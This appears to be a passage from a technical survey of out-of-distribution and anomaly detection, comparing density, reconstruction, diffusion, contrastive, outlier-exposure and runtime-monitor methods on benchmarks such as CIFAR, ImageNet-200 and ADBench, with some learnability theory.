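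The choice of model clearly matters. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models do give these outliers lower densities, though it also finds that their densities far from the normal data can be inaccurate. On tabular data the failure is rare, according to *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026)

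Detectors can be improved without agreement on why density alone fails. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) uses the fact that simple images can vary in only a few independent directions. A region around them can have high density but so little volume that it contains little probability. The paper's detector therefore uses two thresholds, one for density and one for the estimated number of directions in which an image can vary, and it clearly outperforms density alone.

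### Reconstruction

The usual score for an autoencoder is the mean squared difference between an input and the version the network rebuilds from a short code. Using this score assumes that a network trained on normal data will rebuild outliers badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail completely.

They start with principal component analysis, which replaces each input by the nearest point on a flat surface fitted to the data. A linear autoencoder, once fully trained, does the same. If the columns of V are the directions of the surface, the reconstruction of a centred input a, written as a row, is aVVᵀ. Any point on the surface has the form a = cVᵀ, and because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

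aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

A point can be far from all the normal data and still have zero reconstruction error. For example, suppose normal points lie close to the diagonal between (0, 0) and (10, 10), and the detector reconstructs each point by projecting it onto the line through those two points. The point (1000, 1000) is on that line, so its error is zero. A normal point at (5, 6) is reconstructed as (5.5, 5.5) and has a mean squared error of 0.25, so it looks more anomalous than (1000, 1000).

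Most modern autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, these units may stop switching on or off, and the network then behaves like a linear one. In two-dimensional experiments, Bouman and Heskes found areas of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly avoided this but left a strip of low error between two clusters of normal points.

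They then trained an autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers, and searched the possible codes for suspicious regions. One code produced an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. When the normal digits were 0 and 1, a blend of the two had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for normal images.

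These images came from a deliberate search, so the experiment shows that such blind spots exist but doesn't measure how often real outliers fall into them. Some blind spots appeared or not depending on the random starting weights, and some vanished after one pass through the data and returned after the next. Good results on normal data can't show whether a particular network has a blind spot, and an attacker might find one before the developers do. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such inputs before relying on an autoencoder.

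### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from normal images. To use one as a detector, we add noise to an input, have the model remove the noise, and measure how far the result is from the original. But outliers can again be easier to rebuild than normal inputs. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) analyses why.

A one-dimensional version of their example has two equally common normal inputs, −1 and 1, and an outlier at 0. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2, a noisy value could easily have come from either normal input, so the prediction with the lowest average squared error is near 0, where the outlier is. The average squared error is about 0.80 for normal inputs and 0.17 for the outlier. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it is almost always clear which input a noisy normal value came from, and the average squared error is almost zero for normal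 inputs and about 0.80 for the outlier.

At both noise levels, however, the prediction changes fastest around 0, where small differences in the noisy value push it towards −1 or 1. DUO therefore combines reconstruction error with a measure of sensitivity. It shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and measures how much the network's internal activations change. To choose which layer to measure, it uses rotated and flipped normal images as artificial outliers.

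Javid and colleagues report an average AUROC of 89.7% for DUO and 83.8% for the next best method over 12 pairings of four image datasets. DUO did poorly on some pairings. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, its AUROC was 65.7% on CIFAR-10 images and only 54.4% on photographs of faces, even though faces hardly resemble most CIFAR-100 classes.

### Self-supervised features

Pixels are an awkward space in which to measure either density or distance. Contrastive learning produces more useful features without labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains a network to give them similar feature vectors. For a copy with features z and a partner with features z⁺, the loss is

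−log [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ)]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. The loss is low when z is close to its partner and far from copies of other images. The network therefore has to represent whatever distinguishes individual images, including details that are unnecessary for telling cats from trucks.

CSI ("contrasting shifted instances"), a 2020 method, also rotates images and treats the rotated copies as different images, much like artificial outliers. It scores a new input by multiplying its similarity to the closest training image by the length of its feature vector, and a low score marks an outlier. Rotation works better for photographs, which have a usual way up, than for microscope images, where a rotated picture is just as normal as the original.

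Developers can also use features from a model someone else trained. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used DINOv3, a family of models trained without labels on a very large collection of images. They left the models unchanged and computed a Mahalanobis distance with a single average for all normal images instead of one per class.

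Larger models helped most on near-OOD images. With 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data, the average AUROC on two near-OOD sets rose from 70.7% for the smallest of three models to 79.7% for the middle one and 88.7% for the largest. The larger models' better features also made the choice of score less important. A detector that trains a small diffusion model on the features was 9.3 percentage points worse than the Mahalanobis distance with the smallest model but only 0.5 points worse with the largest.

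The table compares AUROC for label-free detectors with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Density, PixelCNN++ | 9.5% | – |
| Likelihood ratio | 93.1% | – |
| Diffusion reconstruction, in tests by Barkley and colleagues | 39.0% | 53.6% |
| Diffusion reconstruction, in tests by Javid and colleagues | 94.4% | 61.8% |
| DUO | 98.6% | 87.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, largest DINOv3 model | 98.3% | 97.0% |

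Both diffusion reconstruction rows refer to the same published method, DDPM-OOD, so small differences between papers mean little. DINOv3's lead on CIFAR-100 is large enough to take seriously, but it learned its features from far more than the CIFAR-10 images, probably including many of the kinds of object that serve as outliers in the test.

### Outliers in the training data

All these detectors rely on their training data being normal, which nobody can be sure of without labels. Methods such as WOODS and SAL can benefit from outliers in a mixture because they also use inputs known to be normal. A label-free detector is trained only on the mixture, so even a perfect density model learns the combined density of normal inputs and outliers.

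Outliers in the training data do more damage when they resemble each other. Suppose that normal data follow a standard Gaussian and that 1% of the training data are outliers. If the outliers are spread evenly over the whole range, they add the same small amount to the density everywhere and leave the ranking of inputs unchanged. If they cluster around 6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at 6 is about 0.04, the same as at 2.14. The detector then scores an outlier at 6 as more normal than the 3% of normal inputs beyond ±2.14. A fault that recurs in a factory's records is therefore more harmful than the same number of unrelated faults.

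Flexible models are more vulnerable to contamination because they can fit such a cluster. A single Gaussian fitted to the same data would place 6 about five standard deviations from the mean and still reject it. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders, which are flexible, easily learned to reconstruct anomalies in their training data, making them useless as detectors. A k-nearest-neighbour score resists contamination as long as the training set contains fewer than k similar outliers.

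Contamination also affects the threshold. A developer might choose one that accepts 95% of the training data. If 10% of those data are outliers, the detector accepts at least half of the outliers, even if it ranks every outlier as more anomalous than every normal input.

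## Do detectors trained on outliers beat those that are not?

Detectors trained on outliers sometimes win by a wide margin and sometimes do worse than a plain classifier trained without them. The result depends mostly on how closely the test outliers resemble the training outliers. Researchers have chosen these two sets in very different ways, so their conclusions differ.

### Familiar and unfamiliar outliers

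In early studies, researchers often tuned a detector on one outlier dataset and tested it on other images from the same dataset, as Liang and colleagues did with ODIN. To find out how much this inflated the results, Shafaei and colleagues designed OD-test, the three-dataset comparison described earlier. The detector learns from normal images and one set of known outliers, and is then tested on a third dataset it has never seen. The datasets included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and random noise. Shafaei and colleagues tested each method on all 308 compatible combinations, weighting normal images and outliers equally so that guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

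A two-class network trained on the normal images and the known outliers was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its accuracy averaged 68% on the third. ODIN, which uses outliers only to choose its two settings and a threshold, did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit the known outliers, the more the two-dataset test overstated its accuracy.

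These 2019 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Each detector learned from a single outlier dataset, which could be as narrow as digits or noise, whereas later methods use far more varied outliers. Some of the errors may come from thresholds that suited the known outliers but not the new ones. OD-test can't show whether using outliers helps, because every detector in it used them, if only to set a threshold.

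In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared detectors with and without labelled outliers. They ran 30 algorithms on 57 datasets, mostly tables of measurements from fields such as medicine and finance. Fourteen of the algorithms use no labels, nine are ordinary classifiers, and seven are "semi-supervised", which here mostly means that they learn from a few labelled anomalies together with unlabelled data. Han and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing, and revealed the labels of only some training anomalies. If a training set contains 1,000 anomalies and 1% are labelled, 10 have labels and the other 990 remain in the unlabelled data.

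| Training anomalies with labels | Semi-supervised methods, median AUROC | Ordinary classifiers, median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75.6% | 60.8% |
| 5% | 81.0% | 72.7% |

Most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one with only 1% of the anomalies labelled, while most ordinary classifiers needed 10%. The semi-supervised methods probably did better with few labels because they also learned from the unlabelled data.

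Labels also helped with recurring anomalies, which a detector trained without labels can mistake for normal data. When Han and colleagues copied every anomaly until it appeared six times, the median AUROC of the unsupervised methods fell by 16%, while that of the semi-supervised methods hardly changed. Swapping 5% of the labels also had little effect, lowering the median AUROC of the methods that use them by less than 2%.

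OD-test and ADBench give different results because they choose training outliers differently. ADBench draws its training and test anomalies at random from the same collection, so a kind of fraud that appears in one set will usually appear in the other, and the density ratio that a two-class detector learns is right for the test. In OD-test, the training outliers come from a different dataset than the test outliers, so the learned ratio may be badly wrong. ADBench therefore measures how much labels help against known kinds of anomaly, while OD-test measures how well detectors handle new kinds. A bank that faces the same frauds every month is more like the ADBench setting, and a self-driving car in an unfamiliar scene is more like OD-test.

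### When a good assumption beats labels

Labels don't always help, even when the training and test anomalies come from the same source. Han and colleagues showed this with artificial anomalies. They fitted a statistical model to the normal data in each dataset, used it to generate new normal data, and changed it in four ways to produce different kinds of anomaly.

| Kind of anomaly | How it differs from normal data | Best unsupervised method | Did most methods with labels beat it? |
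|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Same centres as the normal clusters, but five times the variance | Local outlier factor | No |
| Global | Spread evenly over slightly more than the normal range | Nearest-neighbour distance | No |
| Dependency | Each feature looks normal, but the usual relations between features are missing | Nearest-neighbour distance | No |
| Clustered | Grouped together away from the normal data | One-class support vector machine | Yes |

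The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Only one of the 16 methods that use labels ever beat it on local anomalies, and that method needed labels for more than half of the anomalies.

A calculation for a single cluster helps to explain this. Suppose that the normal data follow a Gaussian distribution in D dimensions, and that the anomalies follow the same distribution with five times the covariance. If d is the Mahalanobis distance of an input x from the centre, then

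log(p_in(x)/p_out(x)) = (D/2) log 5 − 0.4 d²

With equal numbers of normal inputs and anomalies, the ideal detector rejects any input with d² above about 2D, whatever its direction from the centre. A method that measures how isolated an input is already applies roughly this rule. A classifier has to learn it from examples, and a few labelled anomalies lie in only a few of the possible directions. Clustered anomalies favour the classifier, because a handful of examples is enough to locate the whole group.

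Han and colleagues conclude that knowing the type of anomaly can be more useful than having some of the labels. But a developer needs that knowledge before choosing a method, and no unsupervised method did well on all four types. The local outlier factor did poorly on clustered anomalies. On the original datasets, which mix several types, none of the 14 unsupervised methods was statistically better than the others.

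### Where the surrogate outliers come from

Developers of image classifiers usually want to detect kinds of outlier that nobody has labelled. Zhang and colleagues therefore made sure that training and test outliers never shared a category in their OpenOOD benchmark. For the two CIFAR datasets, they started with the 800 ImageNet categories that don't appear in Tiny ImageNet, removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, and used photographs from the other 597 as training outliers. For ImageNet-200, which uses 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data, they took the training outliers from the remaining 800.

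They then trained a ResNet-18 three times with each method. The table gives average AUROC for the softmax score, for the best of the 30 methods in the main comparison that don't train on outliers, and for Outlier Exposure.

| Normal data | Test outliers | Softmax score | Best method not trained on outliers | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 88.0% | 92.7% (RotPred) | 94.8% |
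| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.7% | 96.7% (LogitNorm) | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.3% | 81.1% (largest logit) | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 77.8% | 88.4% (RotPred) | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 83.3% | 83.7% (temperature scaling) | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 90.1% | 94.5% (NPOS) | 89.0% |

RotPred also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, and LogitNorm keeps the overall size of the logits fixed during training. NPOS trains on synthetic outliers made from normal data.

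Outlier Exposure wins all three near-OOD comparisons and loses all three far-OOD ones. On ImageNet-200, it detects far-OOD images slightly less well than the plain softmax score. The fourth column is a demanding standard because it shows the winner of each row, chosen after the test. No developer could have known to use RotPred in one row and NPOS in another. Even so, training on outliers does not guarantee success, since the other three methods trained this way scored below the fourth column in every row.

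Outlier Exposure has its largest lead on near-OOD images, which is surprising because these are supposed to be the hardest. Its 88.3% for CIFAR-100 is the average of two very different results, 99.89% on Tiny ImageNet and about 77% on CIFAR-10. The training outliers share no categories with Tiny ImageNet, but both sets consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs. The network can therefore learn what distinguishes such photographs from CIFAR images, including traces of the selection and resizing process, which Bitterwolf and colleagues warned about. This doesn't help with CIFAR-10, because its images and those in CIFAR-100 come from the same collection, which is separate from ImageNet.

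Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation. They find that training on outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers, and they attribute the high near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 to the resemblance between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet. Test outliers can resemble training outliers even when the two sets share no categories.

#### Can better labels for the outliers help?

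In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve what a classifier learns from the same surrogates. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to give every class the same probability for every outlier. But a school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, and Wan and colleagues argue that forcing equal probabilities discards information about such similarities and makes outliers harder to separate.

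AOE ("Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure") uses the classifier's prediction, softened with a temperature T, as the training target. Suppose the classifier gives a school bus the logits 6, 2 and 1 for truck, dog and cat. The ordinary probabilities are 98%, 2% and 1%. With T = 2, the targets become 82%, 11% and 7%, so training lowers the classifier's confidence while "truck" remains the most likely class. The method learns T during training, with an extra loss term that pushes the softened predictions towards equal probabilities.

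On CIFAR-100, AOE reduced the average FPR95 on far-OOD images from 54.8% to 46.1%. But on near-OOD images, FPR95 only fell from 30.7% to 30.1%, and AUROC stayed at 88.3%. AOE's better targets didn't make up for the lack of training outliers resembling CIFAR-10.

Relations between classes may also explain less of the far-OOD gain than Wan and colleagues suggest. When they gave the outliers random soft labels, which contain no such relations, they still got about half of the improvement, with FPR95 falling to 50.2%. With a wider network, FPR95 was 36.3% for Outlier Exposure alone and 35.0% for AOE, so the network mattered more than the labels. On ImageNet-200, far-OOD FPR95 was 33.1% for AOE, 35.2% for Outlier Exposure and 25.3% for LogitNorm, which doesn't train on outliers.

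### Larger collections of normal images

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found an even sharper contrast between small and large benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and 300,000 random images as surrogate outliers, Outlier Exposure raised the softmax score's average AUROC over six outlier sets from 93.4% to 98.6%.

They then moved to larger photographs, with ImageNet and separate collections of birds, cars and aircraft as the normal data. Most of the test outliers came from categories missing from the training data, such as other bird species. A further test used ImageNet objects in damaged photographs or artistic renditions as outliers, which is covariate shift that most OOD research doesn't aim to detect. The surrogates were either photographs of scenes from Places or general photographs from a larger collection,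 YFCC15M. The table gives AUROC with the largest logit as the score, averaged over the two test sets in each row.

| Normal data and test outliers | No outliers in training | Outlier Exposure with Places | Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new categories | 77.7% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Birds, new species | 83.8% | 76.5% | 72.7% |
| Cars, new models | 88.1% | 84.9% | 77.7% |
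| Aircraft, new models | 86.6% | 83.8% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet, damaged or artistic images | 77.3% | 71.2% | 73.1% |

Outlier Exposure improved on ordinary training in only one of the ten comparisons. To find out why, Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the training and test outliers in the network's features. The farther apart they were, the worse the detector did. The closest matches for the test outliers were usually among the training outliers on the small benchmark, but often weren't on the large one. For CIFAR-10, training with YFCC15M as the outliers gave worse results than training with the 300,000 random images, which suggests that the choice of training outliers matters as well as the size of the benchmark.

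Contamination may also have worsened the results. A large collection of general photographs almost certainly contains some birds, cars and aircraft, and Outlier Exposure would train the classifier to be unsure about them. This could explain the especially poor results with YFCC15M on the three specialised collections, although Wang and colleagues don't test it. Zhang and colleagues had a related problem with the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. They left outlier training out of that benchmark, partly because it was hard to find training outliers that didn't overlap with the test outliers.

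### The same classifier with and without outliers

Comparisons between whole methods mix the effects of several differences, such as the loss, the length of training and the score. Diers and Pigorsch (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, came closer to isolating the effect of training on outliers. They trained one classifier for each of five image datasets and fed its softmax probabilities to two detectors.

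The first detector, an isolation forest, learns only from the probabilities for normal images. It splits the data repeatedly at random until each point is isolated, and treats points that need few splits as unusual. The second uses gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It learns to separate the probabilities for normal images from those for photographs of food. Diers and Pigorsch tested both detectors on six other image collections, none showing food. The table gives average AUROC.

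| Normal data | Number of classes | Softmax score | Isolation forest, no outliers | Gradient boosting, food as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Cassava leaves | 5 | 85% | 86% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 86% | 71% | 87% |
| Cars | 196 | 66% | 78% | 99% |

Gradient boosting averaged 92% and the isolation forest 85%. Nearly all of that difference came from CIFAR-100 and the cars. On CIFAR-100, the isolation forest was a poor detector, since the plain softmax score, which uses no outliers, did almost as well as gradient boosting. Only the cars provide strong evidence that training on outliers helps.

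The CIFAR-10 test is also flawed. Of its six outlier sets, one shows cars and another shows cats or dogs, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that accepts these images has recognised a familiar kind of object, so it is doubtful whether accepting them should count as a miss.

Diers and Pigorsch's result for cars seems to contradict that of Wang and colleagues, who found that Outlier Exposure made a car classifier worse at detecting outliers. But Wang and colleagues used new car models as outliers, whereas Diers and Pigorsch mostly used pictures of other things. Training on photographs of food can teach a detector how the classifier responds when there is no car in the picture, but training on food or scenes can't teach it to distinguish a new car model from the familiar ones.

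#### Apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, the study of plant diseases, provides another example of easily recognised outliers. Its normal data are photographs of apple leaves in five classes, one healthy and four diseased. The supervised detectors in the table were all trained on the same 1,600 photographs of varied objects. AUROC is measured on three test sets that were new to all the detectors.

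| Detector | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | No | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | No | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy-margin fine-tuning | Yes | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra output for outliers | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Every detector trained on outliers beats both of the others on all three test sets. But the softmax score is an unusually weak baseline here. Its AUROC on flowers is close to chance, given as 41.5% in one place and 58% in another. These add up to about 100%, so someone may have reversed the score in one of the calculations. The same classifier reaches an AUROC of 81% on flowers, almost as high as Outlier Exposure, when the score is instead the distance to the five nearest training images in its feature space. Much of the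 apparent benefit of training on outliers was therefore available on this test set without them.

Outlier Exposure and energy-margin fine-tuning use the same labelled outliers as the detector with an extra output, so access to them can't explain the gap. The paper treats that detector as an upper limit because it assumes that labelled outliers are available from the beginning, but the starting point of training is a likelier reason for the gap. The detector with the extra output started from a general ImageNet network and was trained on leaves and outliers together. The other two methods fine-tuned a finished leaf classifier with a much lower learning rate.

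None of the test sets consists of leaves, so a detector can do well by learning to recognise apple leaves and rejecting everything else. In an orchard, it would also need to detect apple diseases that weren't in the training data and leaves from other crops. Those outliers are more like the new bird species in Wang and colleagues' study, for which training on general photographs made detection worse.

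### When is detection learnable from normal data alone?

These experiments leave open whether a better method could make outliers unnecessary. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied this question mathematically. Their learner receives n labelled normal inputs and no outliers, and it chooses a rule h from a fixed family H, such as all the rules that a given network can represent. The rule assigns each input to a known class or rejects it. If outliers make up a share π of the inputs met in use, the rule's average loss is

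R(h) = (1 − π) · R_in(h) + π · R_out(h)

where R_in and R_out are the average losses on normal inputs and outliers. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm can bring the expected value of R(h) as close as we like to the lowest value in H by using enough normal data. The amount of data needed must have a limit that holds for every allowed combination of normal and outlier distributions.

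Their first result is that detection isn't learnable if every combination is allowed, except in a trivial family where all the rules accept and reject the same inputs. A variant of the earlier Gaussian example shows the difficulty. Normal inputs are again centred on 0, but the outliers may lie around either 4 or −4. If they lie around 4, the best rule is still to reject everything above 2, with false-alarm and miss rates that add up to 4.6%. If they lie around −4, the best rule is to reject everything below −2.

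The normal data are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to determine which rule is right. Its best compromise is to reject everything beyond ±2.17, which gives a total error of 6.4% in either case. More normal data can't close the remaining gap of 1.8 percentage points, because the learner lacks information about the outliers.

In this example, normal inputs and outliers overlap slightly. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap, when a perfect rule exists for every combination. This result applies when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of rules has limited flexibility, as with networks of a fixed size. (It also requires that rules in the family can accept infinitely many inputs, and that each input is rejected by at least one rule.) Roughly speaking, the normal data could fill a region of any shape and outliers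 could lie anywhere outside it, so no limited family contains a good boundary for every case.

#### Conditions that make detection learnable

Fang and colleagues also identify situations in which normal data alone are enough. In one, the number of possible inputs is finite, normal inputs and outliers never overlap, and the family contains essentially every possible rule. The learner can then memorise the normal inputs and reject everything else. Digital images meet the first requirement, since a CIFAR image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each. But that allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images, so memorising all the normal ones is impractical.

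When normal data can come from only a finite number of possible distributions, detection is learnable if and only if, for each of them, there are rules that come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss both on the normal data and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. The Gaussian example does not meet this condition, because catching as many outliers as possible means rejecting more normal inputs.

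The third situation is closer to what many unsupervised detectors assume. Normal inputs and outliers together must cover a limited space fairly evenly, meaning that their combined density stays between fixed bounds relative to some reference distribution. The family must also have limited flexibility and contain a perfect rule. Under these conditions, any sizeable region without normal data must contain outliers, so a detector can safely reject it. This is much like training against a uniform background, which depends on the same kind of assumption about where outliers lie.

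Surrogate outliers are another way to supply such an assumption. Fang and colleagues' theorems cover only learners trained without outliers, so they don't show that surrogates solve the problem. The argument from the Gaussian example still applies. Two situations can have the same normal data and surrogates but different real outliers, and training would produce the same detector in both. Surrogates improve detection only to the extent that the real outliers have something in common with them, and we can't tell from normal data whether they do.

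## How do accept-or-reject detectors work, and what changes when their output is graded?

A crisp detector accepts inputs that fall inside a certain region and rejects all others. Some crisp detectors draw a boundary around the normal data as a whole. Others, called runtime monitors, record the activations that normal inputs produce inside a classifier and warn when new activations don't match that record. All the designs below can learn from normal data alone, so they count as unsupervised, although the monitors use class labels.

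### One-class support vector machines

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, set out to learn a function that returns +1 in a small region containing most of the data and −1 elsewhere. Their one-class support vector machine maps each input x to a vector Φ(x), usually in a space with very many dimensions. It never has to compute these vectors, because it needs only their dot products, and a kernel function supplies those directly. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

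k(x, y) = Φ(x) · Φ(y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / c)

This measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on c. The method then looks for a plane that separates most of the data from the origin by the widest possible margin. For l training inputs, it minimises

½‖w‖² + (1/(νl)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w · Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here w is perpendicular to the plane, ρ sets the plane's distance from the origin, and ξᵢ measures how far training input i falls on the wrong side. The verdict on a new input is

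f(x) = sign(w · Φ(x) − ρ) = sign(Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ)

The weights αᵢ come from the optimisation. They add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νl). Most are usually zero, so the detector has to store only the training inputs with positive weights, which are called support vectors.

The developer sets the parameter ν between 0 and 1, and these limits on the weights explain its effect. Every training input on the wrong side of the plane has the maximum weight, 1/(νl). The weights add up to 1, so there can be at most νl such inputs. Since no weight can exceed 1/(νl), it also takes at least νl support vectors to reach a total of 1. With 1,000 training inputs and ν = 0.05, the detector rejects at most 50 of them and keeps at least 50 support vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the share of training inputs rejected and the share kept as support vectors both approach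 ν as the data grow. The developer can therefore choose an approximate false-alarm rate, but has to retrain the detector to change it.

The verdict is the sign of a continuous score, the weighted similarity to the support vectors minus ρ. When ν is close to 1, all the weights are nearly equal, and the weighted sum becomes an ordinary density estimate. Schölkopf and colleagues trained the detector on 2,007 handwritten digits with ν = 0.05, adding each digit's class label to its pixels so that mislabelled digits would stand out. They then ranked the rejected images by score and displayed the 20 worst, most of which were atypical or mislabelled. The verdicts alone could have flagged up to 100 images without showing which to inspect first.

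### Enclosing spheres

In the same year, Tax and Duin proposed enclosing the data in a small sphere instead. Their detector accepts x if Φ(x) lies within a radius R of the centre a. The squared distance from the centre is

‖Φ(x) − a‖² = k(x, x) − 2a · Φ(x) + ‖a‖²

With a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so only the middle term depends on the input. The detector then accepts x whenever a · Φ(x) is large enough, the same form of test as the plane's. Schölkopf and colleagues report that the two methods are equivalent for such kernels. The sphere method also has an underlying score, the distance from the sphere's centre.

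Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, replaces the fixed map Φ with a neural network. Training moves the network's outputs for normal inputs towards a fixed centre, and the distance from that centre is the score. The network could reach zero loss by sending every input to the centre, which would make it useless as a detector. In their review, Ruff and colleagues discuss ways to prevent this, such as restricting the network's architecture or adding outliers to the training data.

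### Monitors that store activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which neurons in a late layer of a classifier are active. They write a ReLU neuron's output as 0 if it is zero and 1 if it is positive, so outputs of 0, 0 and 2.7 give the pattern 001. For each class, the monitor stores every pattern produced by a correctly classified training image. If the classifier labels a scooter as a car, but the scooter's pattern isn't among those stored for cars, the monitor raises a warning.

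The monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in up to γ positions. With γ = 1, a monitor that stores the pattern 001 also accepts 101, 011 and 000. All the accepted patterns are held in a compact graph called a binary decision diagram. The monitor checks a pattern against it one neuron at a time, so the worst-case lookup time doesn't depend on the number of patterns. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the predicted class.

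They tested the monitor on MNIST digits with a classifier that misclassified 1.19% of them. The last column of the table can be calculated from that rate and the other two columns.

| Tolerance γ | Images that trigger a warning | Warnings that concern misclassified images | Misclassified images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

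With a higher tolerance, each warning is more informative, but the monitor misses more errors. All these images were normal digits, so the test measures how well the monitor detects classification errors, not outliers.

Unlike the one-class support vector machine, this monitor doesn't compute a score to reach its verdict. A developer can derive one by counting the positions in which a new pattern differs from the nearest stored pattern. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a later version that keeps the patterns in plain arrays, which makes this count easy to compute on a graphics processor. But activations of 0.01 and 50 both become 1, so no score derived from the patterns can distinguish them.

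### Bounding boxes

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) store the range of each neuron's activations instead. If the first of two neurons stays between 0 and 1 on the training data and the second between 2 and 5, the monitor accepts any input whose activations fall inside the box [0, 1] × [2, 5]. A single box around a class can include a lot of empty space, so they divide each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an input if its activations fall inside at least one box for the predicted class. If the monitor covers several layers, the input has to pass at every layer.

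The test for a box only compares numbers with limits, so it doesn't compute a score either, but one can be constructed from the limits, as shown below. Boxes can also reproduce the familiar detector that rejects inputs whose highest softmax probability is below 0.9. This takes one box per class, with the range [0.9, 1] for that class's probability and no limits on the others.

### What a simple region makes possible

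A box for d neurons consists of 2d numbers, regardless of how many training images were used, and a check takes at most 2d comparisons. In tests by Henzinger and colleagues on MNIST, a box monitor on four layers checked 10,000 images in 2 seconds, while a pattern monitor on one layer took 17 seconds. The pattern monitor also ran out of memory on a layer with 84 neurons. The box monitor took longer to build: about 159 seconds for clustering and 8 for computing the limits, compared with 48 seconds for the pattern monitor.

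More complex shapes can follow the data more closely, but they take more computation. Henzinger and colleagues tried "octagons", which add diagonal limits for every pair of neurons. These took 121 seconds on a single layer, while boxes on four layers caught more unfamiliar images with fewer false alarms. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chose boxes over more complex shapes, partly because boxes need little memory to store and little computation to build and check.

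Engineers can inspect a box and see which neuron left its range. Box and pattern monitors also never reject the correctly classified images they were built from, so a warning means that the input is not one of those images. Cheng and colleagues argue that this certainty makes such monitors easier to certify than detectors with statistical guarantees. However, it applies only to the training data and does not ensure that the monitor will catch outliers.

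#### Boxes and formal verification

Boxes also help engineers prove that a network can't produce certain dangerous outputs. A proof that covers every possible camera image is usually impractical, because images have too many dimensions and nobody can specify precisely which ones show a road. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem for an Audi network that computes where a car should go next. The proof assumes that the activations at a late layer stay inside a box, and the monitor checks this assumption while the car is driving.

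Suppose the box is again [0, 1] × [2, 5] and the rest of the network computes 2v₁ + v₂ from the two activations. For any input the monitor accepts, the output then lies between 2 and 7. If only outputs above 8 are dangerous, no accepted input can produce one, and we can prove this without examining any images. The proof doesn't show that the output is correct, since an output between 2 and 7 can still be wrong.

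### Extreme points and false alarms

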